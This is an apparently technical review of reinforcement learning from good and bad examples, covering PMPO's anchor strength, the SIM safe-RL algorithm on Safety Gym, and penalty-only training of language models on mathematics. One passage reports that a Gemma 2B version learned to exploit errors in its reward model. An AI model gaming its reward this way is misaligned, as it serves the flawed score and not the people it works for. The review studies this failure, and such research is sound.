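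This has the same optimum as cloning the good set, but nobody needs to label any trajectories good. It also has the same weakness as good-only cloning when no available policy can produce the filtered distribution.

The anchor supplies the missing information through the same subtraction as in Chen and colleagues' mixture of good and bad parts, so the policy is learning from the starting policy as well as from bad trajectories. If the starting policy never does anything useful, the subtraction leaves nothing worth keeping.

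Both terms become infinite when the policy stops producing bad trajectories, but in opposite directions, and at β = 1/b they cancel exactly.

### How strong the anchor has to be

Abdolmaleki and colleagues replace 1/b with a tunable parameter β. Changing β changes the total coefficient of log P(τ), which is β · P0(τ) for a good trajectory and (β − 1/b) · P0(τ) for a bad one.

If β is above 1/b, both coefficients are positive, so training behaves like cloning with less weight on the bad trajectories. The optimal probabilities are proportional to the coefficients, which add up to β − 1. The share of bad trajectories at the optimum is therefore

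(βb − 1) / (β − 1)

If β is below 1/b, the coefficient of the bad trajectories is negative. Training can then raise the objective without limit by pushing their probability towards zero, so there is no optimum.

In the paper's counterexample b is 0.2, so the exact strength is 5.

| β | Bad trajectories at the optimum | Expected return | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | No optimum | – | – |
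| 5 | 0% | 6.75 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 11.1% | 6.22 | 1.44 |
| 100 | 19.2% | 5.84 | 1.77 |

When b is uncertain, setting β too high is safer than setting it too low. Too strong an anchor limits the improvement, but the policy still does better than the starting policy's return of 5.8 and cost of 1.8, whereas too weak an anchor makes the objective unbounded.

It is easy to mistake the complaint rate for the true share of bad runs, but this mistake errs on the side of safety. In the earlier example, passers-by complained about 3% of the delivery robot's runs but missed half of the violations. If they missed them at random, the true share of bad runs is 6% and β should be about 17. An operator who used the complaint rate instead would set β to 33, which would cut violations from 6% to about 3%.

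An anchor that is slightly too weak does very little damage when each route has a separate score. At β = 4, the probabilities of s2 and s3 would settle at about 23% and 77%, close to the filtered 25% and 75%, while the score of s1 would keep falling forever. In a neural network, however, that endless fall changes parameters that other behaviour depends on.

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* trained Llama 3 8B on its own answers to grade-school mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for right answers, −1 for wrong ones, and no anchor. The unmodified algorithm improved the model at first. By the end, however, most of the model's answers were degenerate and did not contain the phrase that introduces the final result, even though the training data included correct answers.

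Abdolmaleki and colleagues average the rejected examples separately for each state or prompt, so the right anchor strength β depends on how often the policy errs there. β should be 2 in a state where half of the actions are bad, and 100 where one in a hundred is bad. The researchers acknowledge that the ideal β varies but use a single value for simplicity. A β tuned on common mistakes may therefore be too weak for rare ones. In theory, averaging the rejected examples across all states would avoid this problem. States with few rejections would then contribute less to the penalty, and β = 1/b would be right everywhere, where b is the overall share of bad examples.

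A reviewer may sometimes reject an action and sometimes accept it. The coefficient of an action is then its starting probability times (β − r/b), where r is the chance that the reviewer rejects it. These coefficients still add up to β − 1, so if β is less than 1, at least one is negative and the objective has no upper limit. The same is true when β is exactly 1, unless the reviewer rejects every action equally often. So β must be above 1 whenever the labels are informative, and β = 1/b is always enough.

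### Does the anchor cancel the bad examples?

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* takes a less favourable view of anchoring. REINFORCE raises or lowers the log-probability of each trajectory in proportion to its reward minus a constant, called the baseline. The baseline changes the average update only when the trajectories come from a policy other than the current one. The paper proves that a negative baseline then has the same effect as anchoring the current policy to the one that produced the trajectories.

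With rewards of 1 and −1, training is sure to be stable only if the baseline is −1 or lower. At a baseline of −1, good trajectories have a weight of 2 and bad ones a weight of 0, so the bad ones don't affect training. The paper's objection is that this loses the information they contain.

This is the same cancellation that happens at β = 1/b. Whether bad examples contribute anything to PMPO at that strength depends on where the anchor comes from. If it is calculated from the same labelled trajectories, each bad example cancels itself out, and only cloning of the good examples is left. If it comes from the starting policy's own probabilities, or from a large stock of unlabelled recordings, there are no labelled good examples to rely on instead, so the bad examples are the only evidence about what to remove.

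*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* instead multiplies the weight of a bad trajectory by the ratio of its current probability to its original one, capped at 1, so the trajectory has less effect on training as it becomes less likely. This keeps the objective bounded without an anchor, much as φ(u) = e^u does. With bad examples alone, though, every policy in Lemma 2 would still be optimal under this objective.

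The paper's experiments always included some good examples. Accuracy was highest when good examples had an effective share of about 10–20% of the training data, so bad examples can make up most of the useful data. Accuracy fell when the share of good examples was much higher, or when it was so low that nearly all the data was bad.

*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to want an anchor when training on recordings. It examines which updates, within a broad class for language models, leave the best policy unchanged once training reaches it. Without a KL term, an update must weight each whole trajectory by how much more likely the new policy is to produce it than the old one. The variance of these weights typically grows exponentially with trajectory length. A KL term with a suitable baseline makes the weights unnecessary.

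Cao and colleagues also prove that shifting the baseline by a constant makes training pessimistic, meaning cautious about behaviour that the recordings seldom show. The trained policy then performs about as well as any policy that the recordings cover well, up to an error that depends on the amount of data. Without the shift, their guarantee requires recordings that cover every policy under consideration. They work with numerical rewards and assume that each action has a fixed result. The assumption of fixed results suits a language model, where each new token is added to the text, better than it suits a robot on a street.

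### What PMPO achieved with one kind of label

Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested training on accepted examples only, rejected examples only, and both. Their clearest figures come from a simulated robot arm that stacks coloured blocks using camera images. They trained a value function, a network that predicts future reward, on 140,000 recorded episodes from an earlier training run. They used it to label the actions in the first 40,000 episodes as accepted if they did better than expected and rejected otherwise. Behaviour cloning on all 140,000 episodes served as the anchor.

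| Training signal | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning on all recordings | 24 |
| Accepted examples plus cloning | 26 |
| Accepted examples only | 27 |
| Rejected examples plus cloning | 77 |
| Accepted and rejected examples plus cloning | 93 |

Adding the rejected examples to cloning more than tripled the reward, while adding the accepted examples alone barely changed it. Cloning had already taught the robot what the accepted examples show, along with many mistakes, and only the rejected examples showed which behaviour to avoid. Adding the accepted examples to the rejected ones raised the reward by another 16 points.

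These results probably overstate the advantage of bad labels. Abdolmaleki and colleagues say they built the data set to make the effect strong, and that the effect might be weaker in more natural settings. Comparing 26 with 77 is fairer than comparing 27 with 77, because both kinds of label came from the same episodes and both robots had the same anchor. In the latter comparison, the accepted-only robot learned from part of 40,000 episodes, while the other also had the full 140,000 to copy. The labels also came from a value function trained on rewards, which an operator with only complaints would not have.

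The team also trained simulated bodies to walk, run and handle objects in the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of control tasks. In each state, the current reference policy proposed four actions and a learned value function ranked them. The top two counted as accepted and the bottom two as rejected. Training on only the rejected actions performed well with a sufficiently strong anchor, but could collapse quickly without one.

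The team tried β values of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. Rejected-only training needed a β above 1, consistent with the argument about varying labels. In their main experiments they used 2, which equals 1/b when half of the examples are rejected. Accepted-only training worked about equally well at every value. When both kinds of label had equal weight, the best results generally required a β above 0.5.

These runs also avoided a limit of filtering with fixed labels, which leaves nothing to remove after one round. The team used a recent copy of the policy as the reference, updating it at intervals, instead of keeping the starting policy. Because the labels were relative, there was always a worse half of each new copy's trajectories to reject, so the policy could keep improving from rejections alone.

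The last test used Gemma 2B, a small language model. It generated four answers to each of 500,000 prompts, and a reward model trained on human preferences labelled two as accepted and two as rejected. Training on rejected answers alone was again stable when β was above 1, and the model learned faster from both kinds of label than from either alone. GPT-4, used as a judge, rated the trained model's answers above the original model's.

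Partway through training, however, the win rate of the version that used both kinds of label dropped. It had learned to exploit errors in the reward model, and did so sooner than the other versions. Answers were labelled rejected only because the reward model scored them low, so a version that learned more efficiently from the labels also learned the reward model's mistakes faster.

All of these experiments depend on a good estimate of the KL divergence, and Abdolmaleki and colleagues name this as a limitation of the method. For a language model, they could calculate the divergence exactly at each token, because the reference model gives a probability for every possible next token. For the stacking robot, they had no such probabilities and relied on the large number of unlabelled episodes to estimate it.

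Demonstrations can replace the starting policy as the source of good behaviour. *Feedback Manipulation Regularization* (2026) adds feedback to an offline method that imitates demonstrations, and compares training with and without the positive part of that feedback. In six comparisons on two navigation tasks, the success rates differed by less than four percentage points, and in five of them the rate was higher with negative feedback alone. These differences are small relative to the spread between evaluations, so they don't show that positive feedback is harmful. They suggest that it adds little when the policy already has good behaviour to copy.

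## What did the experiments with simulated robots find?

Hoang and colleagues tested learning from good and bad trajectories on simulated robots, mostly with an algorithm they call SIM, for "self-imitation". SIM got more reward than rival safe methods while staying within the cost limit. Their theory describes cloning, but they expected cloning to need too many samples, so they built SIM on visitation distributions instead.

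### How SIM works

SIM alternates between driving and learning:

1. Run the current policy and record a batch of new trajectories.
2. Add those with a high return and a cost within the limit to the good set, and those with a low return or a cost over the limit to the bad set. The rest get no label.
3. Train a classifier, K, to tell the state-action pairs in bad trajectories from those in an equal mixture of good trajectories and the latest batch.
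4. Use K to give the policy a reward for each pair, high if the pair does not look bad, and update the policy by reinforcement learning.
5. Start again with the updated policy.

For step 4, Hoang and colleagues use PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that keeps each update small. The task's own rewards and costs affect training only through the sorting in step 2, so once a run is in the good set, how far its return was above the threshold makes no difference.

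Let d be the current policy's visitation distribution, dG that of the good runs, and dB that of the bad runs, and let m be the mixture (d + dG)/2. SIM maximises KL(m‖dB), the average of log(m/dB) over the mixture, so the natural reward for a pair is log(m/dB). Some invented figures for the delivery robot illustrate this.

| Pair | Share of bad runs | Share of good runs | Share of latest runs | Mixture | Reward log(m/dB) |
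|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pavement, drive on | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | +0.10 |
| Red light, drive on | 0.05 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.01 | −1.61 |
| Red light, wait | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | +1.10 |

Comparing how common each step is in bad runs and elsewhere turns labels on whole runs into a reward for each step. Driving along a clear pavement makes up half of the steps in bad runs, but it is just as common elsewhere, so its reward is close to zero. Driving on at a red light is rare everywhere but more common in bad runs than elsewhere, so it gets a large penalty.

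### The printed formulas point the wrong way

The paper's formulas invert this ratio. They expand the KL divergence as the average of log(dB/m), which is the negative of the divergence, and then train the policy to maximise that average. The classifier as printed outputs high values for bad pairs, and the policy's reward rises with the classifier's output. With these formulas, the robot in the table would receive a reward of +1.61 for driving on at a red light and −1.10 for waiting. The AAAI version by Hoang and colleagues has the same inversion in the main formula and the pseudocode.

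The reward should be high for behaviour that resembles what the policy is meant to copy. *TAD* (2026), a method for training robots to copy a teacher model, uses the same log-odds formula with a classifier that scores the teacher's behaviour highly, so resembling the teacher earns a positive reward. Anyone who implements SIM from the pseudocode should reverse the sign of its reward.

The experiments probably used the right direction. In the appendix, Hoang and colleagues give a modified classifier objective that they adopted for stability. Maximising it gives

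K = (a/2) · (m − dB) / (m + dB)

where a is a positive constant. This K is low for bad pairs and high for the others, as it should be. It also turns negative for bad pairs, although the paper says that K lies between 0 and 1, and the log-odds of a negative number don't exist. The experiments may therefore have used K itself as the reward.

Another advantage of the modified objective is that its K always stays between −a/2 and a/2. In the original, KL(m‖dB) is infinite if the good runs contain even one pair that no bad run contains, so SIM maximises a quantity with no upper limit.

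### A reinforcement learning method with a learned reward

SIM keeps running new trials and uses the labels to learn a reward, which PPO then maximises. Despite its name, it does not imitate a fixed set of recordings. If the robot finds a new way to fail in a trial, that run enters the bad set before the next classifier update, which lets SIM correct itself. As with any training on new runs, the robot may commit violations while it learns.

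SIM is most similar to generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes GAIL as a contest in which a classifier learns to tell an expert's trajectories from the learner's, and the learner earns a reward when the classifier mistakes its trajectories for the expert's. In SIM, the policy makes the classifier's task easier by moving away from the bad runs. Hoang and colleagues attribute SIM's stable training to this cooperation. Applying GAIL directly to both good and bad runs would require a separate classifier for each.

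### The benchmark

The main tests used six tasks from Safety Gym, a standard set of simulated environments. Two robots, a "point" that is easy to steer and a "car" that is harder to steer, each had three tasks: reaching a goal, reaching the right button among wrong ones, and pushing a block to a target. A robot adds to its cost when it enters a hazardous area or hits an obstacle.

The cost limit was 18 per run. Hoang and colleagues first trained a starting policy with a looser limit of 28, because a strict limit can keep a robot from finding high-return behaviour. Many of the starting policy's runs exceeded the limit of 18, but enough stayed below it to supply good examples.

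The starting policy was trained with PPO-Lagrangian, which subtracts a penalty for cost and raises the penalty whenever the policy exceeds the cost limit. PPO-Lagrangian with a limit of 18 was also one of the methods compared with SIM. The others were CPO, CUP and FOCOPS, which build the cost limit into each policy update, and ordinary PPO, which has no limit.

Hoang and colleagues report that SIM had the highest return of the methods that respected the limit on all six tasks, and that PPO-Lagrangian came second overall. Ordinary PPO generally had the highest return of any method but broke the limit by a wide margin. The paper gives these results only as learning curves, with no table of final returns and costs, so the size of SIM's lead is hard to judge. Each curve is an average over six random seeds, and the shaded band shows the standard error. With six seeds, the standard deviation between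 runs is about 2.4 times the standard error, so single runs varied much more than the bands suggest.

The amount of training may also have favoured SIM. All the curves cover 30 million steps, but the strongest starting policy had already been trained for 30 million steps. The paper does not say whether SIM's curves include those earlier steps. If they don't, SIM had up to twice as much experience as PPO-Lagrangian.

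On the two push tasks, SIM did as well as or better than PPO with no cost limit. Since a cost limit can only rule policies out, this means that PPO had not found the best policy and that some of SIM's lead on these tasks came from a better search for reward. When Hoang and colleagues removed the cost limit from both tasks, SIM still improved on PPO, which supports this reading.

They also tried a stricter measure of safety, the average cost of the worst half of the runs. A run counted as good only if its cost plus about 0.8 standard deviations of cost stayed within the limit. With a standard deviation of 10, for example, a run could cost at most 10. SIM again earned more reward than a version of PPO built for the same measure, at about the same cost. It also did well on some easier tasks, in which robots had to stay inside a fixed region or below a speed limit.

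### Did SIM improve on its starting policy?

The benchmark compares SIM with other algorithms, not with the policy it started from. Proposition 1 assumes that the starting policy meets the limit, but a policy trained to a limit of 28 may not meet a limit of 18.

Hoang and colleagues do report the starting policy's return on two of the tasks, for three amounts of training.

| Training of the starting policy | Its return, car button | Its return, car push |
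|---|---|---|
| 10 million steps | 5.3 | 2.9 |
| 20 million steps | 8.9 | 5.1 |
| 30 million steps | 14.4 | 6.9 |

SIM's return curves for the car button task are plotted on scales that end at about 10, while the strongest starting policy had a return of 14.4. If both figures measure return in the same way, SIM made the robot safer on this task but reduced its return. The theory describes an improvement in both return and cost, so this result would fall short of it, though it may be what an operator with a limit of 18 wants.

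SIM achieved its highest return when it started from the policy trained for 30 million steps. It still did better than PPO-Lagrangian when it started from either of the weaker policies. This is encouraging for an operator whose current policy is mediocre, although the doubt about the total number of steps applies here too.

### Removing the good or the bad examples

Hoang and colleagues tested whether both kinds of example were necessary by removing each in turn. They ran six versions on the car button and car push tasks.

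| Version | Examples | What the classifier separates |
|---|---|---|
| SIM | Good and bad | Bad runs from good and current runs |
| SIM, bad-only | Bad | Bad runs from current runs |
| SIM, good-only | Good | Nothing, as described |
| GAIL, good-only | Good | Good runs from current runs |
| GAIL, bad-only | Bad | Bad runs from current runs |
| GAIL, both | Good and bad | One classifier for each set |

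The full version of SIM gave the best combination of return and safety on both tasks. These results are also shown only as curves. Hoang and colleagues conclude that training needs both good and bad trajectories.

The good-only version of SIM can't support that conclusion if the team built it as they describe, by simply removing the bad part of the classifier's objective. The good runs and the current runs are on the same side of that objective, so without the bad runs the classifier has nothing to separate, and its best output is the same for every pair (a/2 in the modified version). A constant reward doesn't favour any action over another in runs of fixed length, so this version would fail however useful the good examples were.

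GAIL trained only on good examples is a more reasonable test of good-only learning, and it also did worse than SIM. But unlike SIM, it lacks the bad examples and is trained adversarially, so either difference could explain the gap.

The cleanest comparison is between the full version of SIM and the bad-only version, which differ only in the good examples. Adding those examples helped on both tasks. The experiments therefore give better evidence that adding good examples to bad ones helps than that adding bad examples to good ones does. PMPO's block-stacking test, where the rejected examples accounted for most of the improvement, is stronger evidence for the value of bad examples, although its designers built the data to show that effect.

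Two tasks are enough to show that learning from bad examples alone can fall short, which is all Proposition 2 claims, but too few to show how often it does. Both tasks also use the same robot and simulator, and the same team chose the settings for every version.

### Cloning earned the most and broke the limit

Hoang and colleagues tested cloning on two other tasks, in which the point and the car had to reach a goal. Cloning good behaviour gave the highest return on both but broke the cost limit. The paper describes this clone as trained with "one 'good' demonstration", which may mean a single run or only the good set. Cloning with both sets gave policies that were either unsafe or low in return. SIM earned a high return within the limit on both tasks.

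Surprisingly, clones of the good runs were unsafe. Every run in the good set has a cost of at most 18, so a policy that exactly reproduced the distribution of those runs would meet the limit. The clones must have failed to reproduce it. One likely reason is that small copying errors took the robot into situations that the good runs did not cover.

Luck is another possible reason. Safety Gym's hazards are partly random, so a careless run may stay within the limit because the hazards happened to be out of the way. Suppose a robot always drives the same way, and its runs have a cost of 8 on easy layouts and 38 on hard ones, which are equally common. Only the runs on easy layouts count as good. A clone of those runs learns the same driving but meets both kinds of layout, so its average cost is 23, the same as the original robot's. It can't match the filtered distribution, which contains only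 easy layouts, because a policy can't choose its layout.

These results also limit what we can conclude about the theory from the experiments. Lemma 1 and Proposition 1 describe cloning with both sets, which did badly here. SIM did well, but the propositions don't cover it. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They analysed cloning because whole trajectories are easier to reason about, and chose visitation distributions for SIM because they expected these to work better in practice.

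### When SIM has too few good runs

SIM needs some good runs to begin with. Hoang and colleagues varied the number of runs they took from the starting policy, testing 5, 10, 25, 50, 100, 300 and 500. Larger numbers could give better results, which the researchers suggest may be because the robot then needs less exploration to find out what counts as good. The comparison shows the best performance for each number, so it does not show how reliably SIM works with few runs.

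They also ran SIM from six random starting policies on the point push task, and one of the six never reached a high return. That run succeeded when the threshold for labelling a trajectory good adapted to the current policy's returns, although a fixed threshold did better when the policy could reach it. Six runs are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely, and the 95% confidence interval extends from below 1% to 64%.

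Hoang and colleagues acknowledge the underlying limitation, which is that SIM has few good runs to imitate if the constraints are so strict that the starting policy seldom produces a feasible one.

### A later comparison with mixed results

In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) reran SIM and PPO-Lagrangian on eleven tasks. They report numerical results, but the comparison is not independent because Varakantham also co-wrote the SIM paper. Much of the follow-up work comes from the same group. ML Anthology, a bibliography of machine learning papers, lists *No Experts, No Problem* (2025), on learning from bad demonstrations, under the same three authors as the SIM paper.

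Four of the eleven tasks also appear in the original benchmark, here with looser cost limits.

| Task | Cost limit | PPO-Lagrangian: return | PPO-Lagrangian: cost | SIM: return | SIM: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point goal | 40 | 26.2 | 34.2 | 26.1 | 31.8 |
| Car goal | 40 | 27.4 | 41.7 | 26.4 | 35.4 |
| Point push | 35 | 6.0 | 26.1 | 10.8 | 27.0 |
| Car push | 35 | 3.1 | 20.5 | 2.7 | 21.0 |

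SIM led clearly in the first paper, but here it does so on only one task out of four. On the car goal task, its return was slightly lower than PPO-Lagrangian's, but PPO-Lagrangian broke the limit. Over all eleven tasks, SIM had the higher return on four and PPO-Lagrangian on seven. The looser limits may explain part of the change, since a method that is good at finding safe behaviour has less of an advantage when the limits are easier to meet.

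The table shows the best of six seeds for each method, because Chirra and colleagues wanted an upper bound for their own algorithm to match. Selecting the best seed hides failures. This matters most on the point push task, where SIM has its one large lead and where one of the six runs in the original paper failed.

Chirra and colleagues also compared SIM with their own method, RLSF, giving both methods safety labels but no access to the costs. SIM exceeded the limit on seven of the eleven tasks, counting a violation rate below 1% as none. On a task where a point robot circles inside a safe region, SIM violated the constraint in 35% of steps, compared with 1.9% for RLSF. On a walking task, SIM had no violations, but its return was 993, compared with 2,783 for RLSF. These figures are averages over six seeds.

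RLSF uses the labels to learn which states are unsafe and passes that estimate to PPO-Lagrangian, which still maximises the task's reward. SIM instead merges return and safety into a single good-or-bad label. Chirra and colleagues suggest that merging them may be undesirable when the costs are unknown.

SIM received a label for every run, while RLSF received labels only for runs that took the robot somewhere new. This gave SIM an advantage, but on the goal and push tasks RLSF received a label for every step of those runs, which is much more informative than one label for the whole run. The paper also prints SIM's return condition for bad runs backwards, so that high returns would count as bad, but SIM's strong results with known costs suggest that this is a misprint.

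## Can a language model improve from its failures alone?

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained language models on mathematics problems by penalising wrong answers and ignoring right ones. The models improved about as much as they did under standard methods that use both. This result is compatible with the argument that learning only from bad examples leaves the best policy undetermined, although the two seem to conflict. The explanation lies in where the probability removed from a wrong answer goes.

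### The experiment

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a collection of school competition problems. In each round the model wrote eight answers to each of 1,024 problems. A program compared each final result with the known solution and gave a reward of 1 for a match and −1 otherwise. The bad-only version trained on the wrong answers and the good-only version on the right ones. Neither had an anchor, because both worked better without one.

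For comparison, the team ran PPO and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which both train on right and wrong answers. GRPO scores each answer against the average for the same problem.

The team measured success by Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. To estimate it for one problem, they drew n answers, counted the c right ones and computed

Pass@k = 1 − (ways to choose k of the n − c wrong answers) / (ways to choose k of all n answers)

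With one right answer out of four, for example, Pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5.

When k is high, Pass@k favours models whose answers vary. Suppose model A solves each of two problems half the time, while model B always solves one and never the other. Both have a Pass@1 of 50%, but Pass@8 is 99.6% for model A and still 50% for model B.

These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in per cent:

| Training | MATH, Pass@1 | MATH, Pass@256 | AIME 2025, Pass@1 | AIME 2025, Pass@256 |
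|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Good-only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Bad-only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |

Bad-only training raised Pass@1 on MATH by 12.5 points without any loss at 256 attempts. Good-only training also raised Pass@1, but it lost ground as the number of attempts grew. It fell below the starting model at 4 attempts on MATH and at 16 on AIME, a harder competition. (AIME has only 30 problems, so the gap between 53.3 and 46.7 is two problems.)

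The effect of the training is easier to see in Qwen3-4B, which has a "thinking" mode, where it reasons at length before answering, and a non-thinking mode. Zhu and colleagues trained the model and tested the result only in non-thinking mode. Bad-only training brought its Pass@1 on MATH to 94.0, against 93.9 for GRPO. The untrained model already scored 94.5 in thinking mode, so it already had the ability, and the penalties brought it out in non-thinking mode. Good-only training did not do this, and it lowered Pass@k on MATH.

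### Where the probability goes

A language model holds a score z for every possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities, p_v = e^(z_v) / Σ e^z. Let w be a token that leads to a wrong answer. The calculus gives

∂p_w/∂z_w = p_w(1 − p_w) and ∂p_w/∂z_v = −p_w · p_v for any other token v

To make p_w smaller, training moves each score against its derivative:

- the score of w changes by −p_w(1 − p_w)
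- the score of every other token v changes by +p_w · p_v

Each alternative therefore gains in proportion to the probability it already has. In an example with a step size of 1, three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the first is wrong.

| Token | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.60 | −0.24 | 0.504 |
| Likelier alternative | 0.30 | +0.18 | 0.383 |
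| Rarer alternative | 0.10 | +0.06 | 0.113 |

Both alternatives gain, but the likelier one gains more, and the ratio between them widens from 3:1 to 3.4:1. An entropy bonus, a common way to keep a model's output varied, would instead favour the rarer alternative, raising its score by 0.14 and that of the likelier one by 0.09. Zhu and colleagues object to such bonuses because favouring rare tokens also promotes ones that make no sense.

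The factor 1 − p_w limits the penalty's effect on ordinary language. If a wrong solution contains a comma to which the model assigned 99% probability, the penalty has little effect on it.

Repeating small steps of this kind until the wrong token falls to 1% leaves the likelier alternative at about 95% and the rarer one at about 4%, whereas the filtered distribution would have them at 75% and 25%. Bad-only learning does not distinguish between the two alternatives, so the model's probabilities before training (its prior) determine which of the many optima training approaches. If the prior ranks a right answer just behind the wrong one, bad-only training works well.

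### Why the two kinds of training differ at all

In Zhu and colleagues' equations, a model that is only rewarded for right answers makes the same update, on average, as one that is only penalised for wrong answers. The first method maximises the probability of a right answer and the second minimises the probability of a wrong one, and these probabilities add up to one. Zhu and colleagues nonetheless treat the two methods as distinct ways of learning.

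The difference must come from things the average leaves out. These include clipping and taking several updates from the same batch, but sampling noise is probably the most important. Suppose a problem has two right solutions, each with probability 0.5, and no wrong ones. Good-only training rewards whichever solution the model samples. A single update with a step size of 1 raises that solution's probability from 0.5 to 0.73, so the model then samples it more often. These updates cancel on average but not in any one run, so the model drifts towards a solution it happened to sample early. Bad-only training makes no update here because there are no wrong solutions to penalise. That would explain why good-only training lost so much at 256 attempts, and why the model's output entropy fell quickly under good-only training but stayed near its original level under bad-only training.

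After hundreds of updates on bad examples alone, performance declined noticeably. Zhu and colleagues eliminated the decline by adding the right answers back at a tenth of the weight, a mixture they call Weighted-REINFORCE. On MATH, it matched PPO's Pass@1 of 76.6 and scored 96.7 at 256 attempts. For a model that gets 63% of its answers right, this weighting gives the good examples an effective share of about 15%. That is within the 10–20% range that worked best in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, though that paper used a different model and recorded answers.

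### When the model is weak

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only Qwen models, which are strong in mathematics. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on mathematics and logic puzzles with Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained every version for 300 steps. "Both" stands for DAPO, a relative of GRPO that uses both right and wrong answers. SynLogic is a set of synthetic puzzles, and Operation is the part of the KOR benchmark that tests reasoning with made-up rules.

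| Model and test | Before | Bad-only | Good-only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 40.8 | 68.7 | 70.3 | 71.0 |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5 | 1.5 | 24.8 | 42.6 |
| Llama, MATH500 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 35.7 | 38.6 |
| Llama, Operation | 60.4 | 67.2 | 69.2 | 76.0 |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8 | 0.0 | 13.0 | 21.0 |

On SynLogic, where both models initially solved almost none of the problems, training only on penalties for wrong answers did not improve them. Training only on rewards for the few right answers improved them considerably, and using both improved them most. The Qwen model trained only on penalties still kept its output more varied on the logic tasks, but variety helps little when nearly all the answers a model might give are wrong.

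To see why, suppose two wrong answers have probabilities 0.6 and 0.385 and the right one has 0.015. The update from one sampled answer is that answer's contribution to the average update divided by its probability, so penalising one sample of the first answer lowers its score by 0.4 and raises the others' scores by 0.385 and 0.015. The second wrong answer then rises from 38.5% to 57.5%, while the right one rises only from 1.5% to 1.55%. The next penalty will probably fall on the second wrong answer and return most of the probability to the first. Rewarding one sample of the right answer raises it from 1.5% to 6.4%, but the right answer is sampled only about once in 67 attempts. On average, the 66 penalties in between add up to an equally strong push in the right direction, but they mostly move probability from one wrong answer to the other.

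The training code may have widened the gap. DAPO rescales rewards within each group of answers to the same problem. If one answer in eight is right, it gets a weight of 2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38, so the average weight is about seven times as large in the good-only version as in the bad-only one. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero. Zhu and colleagues switched this kind of rescaling off. Wu and colleagues say they changed only which answers count, which suggests they left it on. A bad-only version with a fixed penalty might have done somewhat better on SynLogic, though I would not expect it to catch up.

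Wu and colleagues conclude that bad-only training works where the model is already capable, as measured by Pass@k. Their Llama results don't fully fit this conclusion, because bad-only training did slightly better than good-only training in mathematics, where they class Llama as weak.

Memorised test problems can't fully explain why bad-only training helps. Given the first 80% of each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-7B completed 40% of the problems word for word, so it had probably seen many of them before. But neither Qwen nor Llama could complete any of the Operation problems checked, and bad-only training still helped Llama on those.

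### Are prohibitions a better kind of teaching?

In *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, Cheng (2026) draws a much broader conclusion from results like Zhu's, without running any new experiments. Cheng argues that no one can fully specify which of two answers is better, because that depends on who is asking, what they know, and how accuracy, tone and length trade off. In Cheng's view, models trained on such comparisons learn shallow substitutes, such as agreeing with the user. Cheng says that what is wrong with an answer can be broken into separate faults that can be checked, such as a false fact, a contradiction or a forbidden instruction. Each new prohibition only narrows the set of allowed answers, and Cheng claims that after enough of them, whatever remains is approximately acceptable.

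The last step matters most. It restates the condition under which learning from bad examples alone is safe in theory, which is that the bad set contains everything unacceptable. The argument leaves open how large that set has to be. In arithmetic, every number except one is a wrong answer, so listing wrong numbers is a very slow way to teach the right one.

Wu and colleagues' experiments on SynLogic puzzles test fairly directly whether prohibitions are better teaching material in themselves. The same program labels answers right and wrong, so both labels are equally clear and checkable. The models learned nothing from the bad answers alone, but they did learn from the good ones. If prohibitions were better, bad-only training should have worked.

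Cheng's argument is stronger as a point about collecting labels. People often find it easier to agree that an answer broke a rule than that it was the best one available, and the same applies to the delivery robot's reviewer. But some prohibitions depend on context as much as preferences do. For example, whether a dosage is dangerous information depends on who wants it. A model that outputs nothing would also satisfy almost every prohibition. Cheng concedes part of this, and would leave helpfulness, creativity and tone to positive examples.

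### Why recorded failures are more dangerous than fresh ones

Zhu's models trained on answers they had just produced, which matters because the push against a wrong answer then fades as the answer becomes rare. If the model gives a wrong answer with probability p, each sample of that answer lowers its score by 1 − p, which is close to 1 when the answer is rare. With fresh answers, the model produces it only a fraction p of the time, so the average push is p(1 − p). In a fixed set of recordings, the answer keeps appearing at the same rate, so the push does not fade. The next table assumes that the answer makes up a tenth of the recordings.

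| Current probability of the bad answer | Average push, fresh answers | Average push, recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.099 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0999 |

The recorded penalty gets slightly stronger as the mistake becomes rarer. A hundred updates lower the answer's score by about 10, which makes its odds roughly 20,000 times smaller, and further updates keep lowering the score. In a network, this continual lowering damages other behaviour in the same way as an anchor that is too weak.

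*Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem is worse for robots with continuous actions. Suppose a policy chooses a steering angle from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a recorded bad angle lies 1 unit from the mean. The gradient of the log-probability is proportional to the distance between the mean and the bad angle, so with a step size of 0.1, the first update moves the mean away by 0.1 units and the second by 0.11. The distance grows by 10% with each update and reaches about 117 units after 50 updates on the same recording.

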